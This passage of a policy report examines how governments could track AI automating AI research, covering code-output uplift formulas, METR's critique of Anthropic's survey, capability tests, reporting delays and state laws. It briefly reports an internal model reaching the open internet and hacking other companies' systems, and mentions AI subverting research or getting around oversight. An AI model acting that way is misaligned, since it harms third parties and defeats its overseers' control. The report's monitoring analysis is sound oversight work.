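If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move most of their time to that work, so coding must have become 23 times faster for total code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller increase in coding speed explains the same output. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

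The close agreement is partly a coincidence. The estimate depends least on σ when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure. At much higher output, σ would matter more.

### Why the true uplift may be lower

Kwa's formula treats all code as equally valuable, but agents probably help most with code where mistakes matter little. He also tried a version in which high-stakes code speeds up much less than low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes coding would now be 22.6 times faster, high-stakes coding would be 2.8 times faster, and the uplift would be 2.49. Across the splits he considers plausible, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

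He gives three main reasons why even these figures could be too high. One is that AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa roughly estimates that their finished changes added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57). Adjusting for this reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and the company's newer models don't seem much wordier.

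Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such code still has some value if people choose sensibly how to spend their time, because an hour spent building the drawing tool should then be worth about as much as an hour of ordinary work. If agents make the tool 25 times faster to build, each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of ordinary coding.

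The hours AI saves can be a poor measure of the value of its work. In April 2026, Claude made 800 software fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of research would greatly overstate what the company gained.

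Kwa's third reason is that researchers may not divide their time in the way that produces the most research, as his model assumes they do. They may also use agents because building things with them can be fun, or because managers encourage it. The developers in METR's trial didn't know that AI was slowing them down.

Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree with Kwa, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Together, these would reduce the eightfold rise to roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible, but he thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric.

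Another problem is that the eightfold figure is an average. If one engineer in ten writes 62 times as much code as before and the other nine write twice as much, the average rise is eightfold, but applying the formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of only about 2.1. An alert based on code per person could therefore go off because a few people run huge numbers of agents. Laboratories should report the median too.

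The uplift could also be higher than Kwa's estimate, because he assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Weighing all this, he considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

The formula can't show whether researchers find better ideas. One reader of Kwa's note said they could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, output per person could grow for a long time without improving the models much.

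### From researchers to progress

Faster researchers still have to share the laboratory's chips. Kwa converts researcher uplift into an R&D speed-up with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

R&D speed-up = U^0.55 × C^0.45,

where C is the factor by which compute has grown. To isolate the effect of AI, C is held at 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then gives a speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

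Applying both formulas to Anthropic's last three published quarters shows how much of the gain is lost on the way from code to progress:

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher uplift | R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8× | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Code output more than tripled between the first and last rows, while the estimated speed-up rose by less than 40%. Under these assumptions, each doubling of code output speeds up progress by about 21%.

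A government could also work backward from the speed-up it wants to be alerted to. To double the pace of AI progress, researchers would need an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. With β at 0.5, code output would have to rise to 3.5², or about 12 times its previous level. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines as human code to do the same work, the laboratory would have to merge about 23 times as many lines as before.

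These levels are much less certain than they look. Kwa's estimate barely depends on σ, but it depends heavily on β, the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. This table ignores wordiness and keeps σ at 1:

| β | Uplift from 8× code | R&D speed-up from 8× code | Code output needed for a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 67× |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 12× |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 6× |

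An alert at 12 times the old output would come long after progress had doubled if researchers used to spend 70% of their time coding, and well before if they spent 30%. The choice of σ also matters a lot at these higher levels of output. With β at 0.5, Kwa's formulas imply that doubling the speed of progress takes about 10 times as much code if σ is 2, but about 29 times as much if σ is 0.5.

The weight on labor is just as uncertain, and Anthropic seems to set it much lower than Greenblatt does. Anthropic's staff survey put the productivity uplift from AI at about fourfold. In the system card for its Mythos Preview model, published in April 2026, the company estimated that it would need roughly ten times that uplift to double its pace of progress through staff productivity. If doubling progress takes a fortyfold uplift, the exponent on labor is about 0.19, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55.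 A fourfold uplift then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3, instead of 2.1 with Greenblatt's exponent. So two people could agree on the productivity uplift at Anthropic and still disagree about whether it should have triggered an alert for a twofold speed-up.

Compute also speeds up progress directly, which a usage metric doesn't measure. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula is equivalent to multiplying research input by about 1.6 annually. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI use would account for only a twofold speed-up. For a government that wants to know how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, the total speed-up matters more than the part caused by AI.

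### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

A laboratory could avoid these formulas by asking its staff directly. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, in which it concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the company's autonomy tests, so they were of little use for ruling anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

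METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence because the lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance. Anthropic would have obtained the same result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or all thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

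The survey may also have steered people toward low answers. Its opening lines said that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially answered above the minimum to clarify their answers, but didn't contact the people whose answers suggested low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting that person as a "no".

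Even a well-designed version of this survey could miss an acceleration. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. Progress might then be much faster, even though the AI could not fully replace a researcher. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation in the months after the model's release. It suggested that Anthropic also report changes in algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on different research inputs.

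### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Since then, Anthropic has reported a growing effect from AI but not a doubling of its pace. In April, it described its progress as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI, with most of the acceleration in engineering and less in research judgment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but it still didn't believe the pace had doubled. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling caused by AI.

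METR's November assessment gives a higher estimate of the overall acceleration. According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the change to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

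Anthropic's statements and METR's findings can both be true. AI made progress about 1.5 times as fast if it caused just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and 1.9 times as fast if it caused all of it. Both figures are below two, but METR's interval is wide enough that the true acceleration could be higher.

METR's 1.9 is also close to the 1.77 that Kwa's calculation gives for the second quarter, but this only weakly supports his method because the two figures cover different periods and have different baselines. Staff surveys are much further from METR's figure. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold productivity gain to METR, which with Greenblatt's exponent would mean progress was 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR measured. The gap would be smaller if labor deserves less weight than that exponent gives it, or if these employees are unusually heavy users.

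Benchmark scores are also imperfect evidence of acceleration. METR measured progress on "well specified tasks", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at the vaguer parts of research. Distinguishing a faster trend from a single good result also takes several new models. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the new trend. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so even a real jump in scores during a period of heavy AI use may not have been caused by AI.

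The evidence was still in dispute in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that the company had told investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi considers that decision impossible to justify with confidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company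 would publish its own analysis within weeks.

A rule based on code output reaching eight times its old level would have triggered an alert in the second quarter of 2026. At that point, Rush's assumptions implied that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and Kwa's implied nearly 1.8. Months later, a government that had asked to hear only about a twofold speed-up caused by AI would still have been waiting for Anthropic to determine whether one had occurred.

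## Whether capability tests warn earlier

A laboratory can test a new model before its staff use it for real work. A capability test could therefore warn a government months before usage figures rise, and even longer before anyone can measure a change in the pace of AI progress. Frontier companies already run such tests and have published thresholds for automated AI research. But most of these thresholds describe an effect on research, which a test alone can't establish. By 2026, the leading models were also becoming too capable for some of the best tests to measure.

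### How a capability trigger works

A laboratory first chooses tasks that represent the work it is worried about. For AI research, these might include fixing bugs, reproducing a published result or making a small model train faster. The laboratory then has to get the model's best performance on those tasks, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

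Elicitation can change the result a lot. A model that solves a task on 30% of its attempts will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if it makes ten independent attempts and a checker reliably picks out a correct one. Anthropic (2026) admits in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques such as this one. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because better tools may later reveal more capability in the same model.

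The laboratory also needs a way to compare the model with people. METR does this with a measure called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

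Finally, someone has to declare that the model has reached a level. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper testing, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

OpenAI went through this process for cyberattacks in August 2026. After a round of tests and expert assessments, it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. About three weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level.

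### What the companies' thresholds measure

The thresholds for AI research are harder to test than those for cyberattacks. This table shows the main AI research thresholds and the evidence that could settle whether a company has crossed them.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Trials or surveys of researchers |
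| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Tests, if OpenAI defines the term |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generation of model improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Dates and capabilities of successive models |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | Capability trends and an estimate of AI's contribution |
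| Google DeepMind | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | A forecast of the model's effect |

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and may change, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Google DeepMind threshold comes from Chan and colleagues' summary of the company's 2025 framework.

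Anthropic's earlier threshold was closer to a test. In March 2025, it set separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Later that month, it published a new version of its policy with a threshold based on compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, it clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The updates it listed for April 29 and May 26 did not change this threshold.

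Only one of the five thresholds, the one about a superhuman research scientist, could be judged by a test alone. But the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It also points out that OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but not its capacity for self-improvement.

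The other thresholds depend on the laboratory as well as the model. Suppose two laboratories have the same model, with the same test scores. One has spare chips and lets the model run thousands of experiments, while the other has none. The model might double the pace of progress at the first laboratory and barely change it at the second.

This is why companies rely on other evidence. Nearly all the researchers in OpenAI's survey preferred its newest model to a mid-career engineer. That is almost exactly the comparison in the company's High threshold, but their answers are opinions rather than test results.

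OpenAI's lagging indicator would also come very late. The company gives the example of a generation of improvement in four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. If the "several months" in the definition means 16 weeks, OpenAI would complete four generations before it met the definition, which would have taken 80 weeks at the 2024 rate.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The statement covers only how AI is currently used, and a model could in principle be capable of RSI before anyone allowed it to try.

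### Why tests should come first

Toner and colleagues consider benchmarks leading indicators because a model has to be able to do a task before people use it for one. The company then has to give the model tools and permissions, and staff have to learn when to trust it. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own metrics lag behind automation, so there may be much less time to respond once the figures look worrying.

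OpenAI now tests models and safeguards at each stage of development. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work. If OpenAI shared the test results with a government at the time of this review, the government would have them before that work began.

Events at Anthropic fit this order. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That month, the AL4 share of the company's research, the part that Claude leads, was still below 1%. It reached 26% six months later. Slow adoption probably explains part of this delay, but Anthropic's staff also had stronger models by August, so some of the rise must reflect new capabilities.

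A test can also warn so early that the warning is hard to act on. Rising scores show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. To set the amount of warning, Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that a test should raise the alarm while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the dangerous level. The company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence.

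Toner and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly models move from easier research work to harder work. They order the work from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. If models took two years to get from engineering to experiments but one year to get from experiments to ideas, strategy might be less than a year away. This forecast would be rough, and there may be little evidence about the hardest work until shortly before full automation.

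### When usage moves first

Usage can rise without any new capability. A laboratory that opens a new data center may be able to run twice as many copies of its existing model. Its agent-workdays per researcher could then double while every test score stayed the same. The increase could still matter to a government because the extra copies might speed up research.

Better tools can have a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory gives its agents direct access to its computing cluster, and the agents start finishing experiments they used to hand back to people. The model hasn't changed, but it would do better on a new test that included this access. The improvement may show up in usage first, because staff use the tools every day while the laboratory runs its full set of tests only occasionally. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its tests to six months so that it wouldn't have to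 rush elicitation. By 2026, usage at the company could change enormously within six months.

Changes in internal usage may also give an earlier warning where there are no good tests, especially for research judgment. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or setting strategy. A realistic benchmark would need a laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and publishing them could put them in the training data of the models they were meant to test.

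Researchers have tested small parts of this judgment. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But the systems were given the two ideas, whereas a research leader has to decide which ideas to consider. Epoch AI similarly argues that an agent that can adapt a small language model in METR's tasks may still be unable to coordinate five projects involving a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

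### METR's measurement ceiling

Tests also stop giving useful warnings once they are saturated, meaning that the best models get almost everything right and a better model can't score noticeably higher. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure it. Its estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

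A test with few long tasks can misjudge a model by chance. Suppose a test has only five tasks that take people more than 16 hours, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one. The model has a 19% chance of completing at least four and a 19% chance of completing at most one, so more than a third of the time it would look much stronger or much weaker than it is. Adding more long tasks would help, but each one takes a skilled person days to complete.

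The ceiling limits where a government can set a threshold. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic has reported, it would have reached a 40-hour working week by about August. But METR's tasks could not have reliably shown whether AI had crossed a 40-hour threshold. Toner and colleagues think that high levels of automation probably require AI to complete tasks that take people several months, which is much further above the ceiling.

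One alternative is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on a list of tasks. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, along with other tests, to set limits on how far AI capabilities may exceed human ones, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

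Perplexity would have its own problems as a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Because those techniques help make agents useful for research, a model could become a much better researcher without a change in its perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code.

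### What a late report costs

Even a usage figure that rises at the right time can reach the government late. Anthropic's AL4 share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, or just over 4 points a month. Suppose a government sets a trigger at 10%, and laboratories report their share as of the last day of each quarter one month after the quarter ends. If the share crosses 10% at the start of a quarter, the government finds out four months later. At Anthropic's average pace, the share would by then be about 27%.

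The delay depends on the reporting rule:

| What the laboratory reports | Longest delay after a crossing | Rise in the share by then |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the quarter, one month later | 5.5 months | 23 points |
| Share on the last day of the quarter, one month later | 4 months | 17 points |
| Share on the last day of the month, ten days later | 1.3 months | 6 points |
| Any crossing, within ten days | 10 days | 1 point |

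A quarterly average causes the longest delay because, when the share rises steadily, the average equals the share in the middle of the quarter. If the share crosses 10% just after the midpoint, that quarter's average stays below 10%, and the laboratory doesn't report the crossing until a month after the next quarter ends.

The last rule in the table requires the laboratory to calculate a figure every day. This is realistic for agent-workdays, which come from automatic logs, but would be harder for the R&D Automation Index, which takes much more work to calculate. Monthly reporting is a reasonable compromise for such an index.

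Assuming a steady rise may also be too optimistic. Shares often follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, growing slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A logistic curve that passes through 1% in February and 26% in August climbs from 10% to about 54% in four months. Under the quarterly rule, the government could learn that the share of work led by agents had passed 10% when it was already above 50%.

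### When one human task remains

Chan and colleagues warn that usage figures may also give too little warning near the end of automation, when a single human task still holds back the overall pace. Automating that last task could increase the pace substantially.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and agents are 30 times as fast at any part they take over. The project can't finish until every part is done.

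| Share of the original work automated | Days per project | Pace compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1× |
| 50% | 51.7 | 1.9× |
| 80% | 22.7 | 4.4× |
| 90% | 13 | 7.7× |
| 100% | 3.3 | 30× |

Raising the share from 80% to 90% makes the project about 1.7 times as fast, while raising it from 90% to 100% makes it almost four times as fast. A government that had watched the share rise to 90% might therefore underestimate the effect of the last ten points. A shortage of chips would probably make the final speedup smaller, since agents can't run experiments faster than the hardware allows.

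Other usage metrics, such as the agents' running time per day, might do better. When 90% of the work is automated, the agents on this project work for 3 of the 13 days and wait for people during the other 10. Once they can do everything, they work all the time, so their running time per day more than quadruples. But a laboratory would probably have given them other projects in the meantime. If its chips were already fully occupied, running time would hardly change, and the improvement would come from choosing better experiments.

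A capability test would help only if it covered the remaining task, which may well be the kind of judgment that current tests cover worst. A government could instead ask laboratories to list the important tasks that people still do and to report when agents take one over. Chan and colleagues' proposed survey on high-stakes decisions could provide some of this information. For a decision such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams, it would ask whether AI generated the options and whether people adopted the AI's recommendation without significant changes. A changed answer for the last major decision that people still made should trigger an alert, even if the total share of automated work rose by only one percentage point.

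### Letting a test start closer reporting

Because tests and usage figures fail in different ways, a government could use a test result to decide when to ask for more usage data. For example, a laboratory might have to report its agent-workdays and share of delegated work once a year, then every month once any of its models, including unreleased ones, reached a time horizon of eight hours.

At Anthropic, this rule would have started monthly reporting around February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the research. The government would have had a baseline and could have followed the rise as it happened. If the share rose at a steady pace, it would have passed 10% in late April or early May, and the government would have known by mid-June, three months before Anthropic published its 26% figure.

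The main advantage of this rule is that a false alarm does little harm. If a model passes the test but is not much use for research, the laboratory only has to send some extra reports, so the government can set a low threshold. Halting development because of the same test result would be much harder to justify.

OpenAI wants international standards that include shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The company does not intend the standards as a licensing system or mandatory testing before release.

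However, the eight-hour threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. A four-hour threshold would have triggered the rule by November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR could not have reliably measured when a model crossed a 24-hour threshold. The leading laboratories have probably passed any level that METR's current tasks can measure, so the rule would mean monthly reporting for them from now on. A test could still help decide when companies that are catching up should start reporting.

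The rule would also miss a rise in usage caused by more chips or better tools, and annual reports would be too slow to catch it. A better rule would require a short quarterly report from every frontier laboratory, with monthly reports after either a test result or a sharp rise in usage. An outside evaluator should run the test, because a laboratory that wanted to avoid monthly reporting would have a reason not to elicit the model's best performance.

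A test result can start closer reporting but can't easily end it, because laboratories don't usually lose capabilities. The government would need a separate rule for ending it, such as a return to quarterly reports if usage stayed low for a year after the test. Monthly reports could resume if a new model scored higher or the laboratory's compute increased substantially.

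## What laboratories can report, and to whom

A laboratory already keeps most of the records it would need to report how much it uses AI in its research. Its version control system stores every change to its code, its cluster scheduler logs every job, and its accounts show what it spends on chips and salaries. But these records usually don't label the work that agents did. Secrecy is the other obstacle, because the figures most useful to a government also tend to be the most useful to competitors. No law in force appears to require a laboratory to report any usage metric, so governments mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish.

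### Where the figures would come from

| Metric | Existing records | What the laboratory still has to build | What competitors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of merged code | Version control | Line-by-line labels for code from AI, people and generators | Very little |
| Share of work delegated | Staff messages, project documents, agent logs | A fixed task list, a grading method and human checks | Which research tasks agents can and can't do |
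| Agents' share of research compute | Cluster scheduler, inference logs, cloud bills | Labels for who designed and who launched each job | Budget, priorities and the timing of large training runs |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Agent logs, payroll | A common rule for subagents and waiting time | How heavily researchers rely on agents |
| Capital share | Accounts, payroll | Almost nothing | How the laboratory divides its budget |

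Agent logs can be incomplete. OpenAI says its published figures miss some of its researchers' use of coding agents because their tools change so quickly. If researchers switch to a new tool that isn't yet counted, reported usage may fall while real usage rises. A laboratory could avoid this by measuring usage on the servers that run its models, since an agent has to call a model whichever tool it uses. It would also have to add its use of other companies' models, which appears on its bills.

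Payroll records show how many people a laboratory employs, but not which of them are researchers. A laboratory with 2,000 people in its research organization, including support staff, might run 6,000 agent-workdays per working day, or 3 per person. If it counted only 1,200 of those people as researchers but still included the agents used by all 2,000, it could report 5 per researcher. A reporting rule should therefore require laboratories to count people and agent-workdays for the same group.

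A laboratory can label new cluster jobs with little effort, but it can't reliably label old ones. A government that might want a compute trigger in two years should therefore ask for the labels now, or it will have no baseline for choosing a threshold.

Delegated work takes the most effort to measure, because someone has to check the grading. Anthropic's index used about 15,000 tasks. Checking one rating in twenty, at ten minutes each, would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time, for every edition of the index.

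### How sensitive the figures are

Chan and colleagues rate each of their fourteen metrics for feasibility, meaning how easily a company could collect it, and for sensitivity, meaning how much the company could lose by disclosing it. These are their ratings for the metrics that bear most directly on a trigger:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations on AI research tasks | High | Low |
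| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

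Capability evaluations do best on both ratings. Companies already publish many results, partly because a good score helps sell a model and recruit staff. But Chan and colleagues warn that a company may leave out weak results or report them selectively. A government that relied on voluntary publication could therefore overestimate capability, though this would at least make false alerts more likely than missed ones.

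AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is probably the most informative metric in the table, but it is the hardest to collect and among the most sensitive. Companies would have to agree on which decisions count, and their reports would reveal how they set strategy.

Compute figures are sensitive because they show how a company's resources compare with its rivals' and how productively it uses them. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. A percentage reveals less than a total, but competitors can combine it with outside estimates of the total. If they think a laboratory spends $25 billion a year on R&D compute, and the laboratory reports that 5% of that compute goes to running its agents, they can infer that it spends about $1.25 billion on them. A monthly breakdown could also show when a laboratory had started a large training run, which might reveal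 when its next model is due.

Chan and colleagues do not rate the sensitivity of the share of code written by AI or the number of agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all volunteered such figures, which suggests that they don't consider company-wide figures very sensitive. A breakdown by team would be more sensitive, because a sudden rise in the number of agents one team uses could reveal a new research priority.

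### Who sees the figures

Usage figures receive the most scrutiny when they are published. Outside researchers can compare companies, notice when a definition changes, and use the numbers in their own forecasts. However, a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when a figure becomes embarrassing, and it may choose metrics that make it look good. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders' knowledge of automation depends on patchy, voluntary releases of this kind.

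A confidential report to an agency can contain much more than a public one. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for such reports, and they suggest starting with four metrics: AI involvement in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share. Companies would be reluctant to publish most of these. The disadvantage is that only the agency can notice a mistake, so it needs staff who understand the data.

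Chan and colleagues also suggest that a government could release confidential data as an industry-wide aggregate. This protects companies well when there are many of them, but there are only a few frontier laboratories. Suppose three laboratories delegate 10%, 20% and 60% of their research, and the government publishes the average, 30%. The first laboratory knows its own figure, so it can work out that the other two total 80%. If the second laboratory also publishes its 20%, the first can calculate that the third is at 60%. An average is also a poor basis for an alert, because a trigger set at 50% would not go off in this example even though the third laboratory is at 60%.

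Outside evaluators can examine records that a laboratory does not release. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would monitor the company's usage metrics, verify its safety practices and report incidents. Such access also helps them check the figures, but its value depends on what they may tell others, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

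The most practical arrangement for an alert is probably to give the agency exact figures every month and the public only a range, such as "25 to 50% delegated". Everyone would know when a laboratory crossed from one range to the next, but competitors would learn little about its budget or methods. Evaluators inside the company could tell the agency if the reported figures left something out.

### What current law requires

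California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing severe risks. According to Chan and colleagues, the framework has to describe how the developer assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

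This is the closest that current US law comes to a usage report. But a company can comply by summarizing why it considers the risk low, without stating how much of its research is done by agents. The recipient, schedule and confidentiality rule already exist, so California could make the summaries far more useful by asking companies to add a few usage figures.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a company to publish a framework that covers models it uses internally. Fist and colleagues point out that neither state's law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated R&D. They add that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, so an employee who reasonably believed that automated research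 was creating a catastrophic danger could report it.

Illinois's SB 315 stands out for requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) presents the laws in all three states as sharing the same core requirements. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework has a usage figure to examine only if the framework contains one, which limits how much audits can contribute to an alert.

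The European Union's AI Act has a numerical trigger based on training compute, not on how a developer uses its model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Two laboratories that trained equally large models could send the same notification, even if one used its model to run most of its research and the other didn't use its model for research at all.

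A code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act also treats automated AI research as a matter of capability, listing it among the capabilities to consider when assessing a model's risks. The Act's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

None of these four laws appears to require laboratories to report a usage figure, and none sets a usage trigger. The US government came closer to regular federal reporting in 2024. That January, it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to gather information privately from AI developers. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent but never finalized it, as Fist and colleagues recount.

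### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would require more information about internal use. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports that include a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Larger developers would face more requirements. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), all frontier developers would publish a report on each new model, but only the very largest would need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate.

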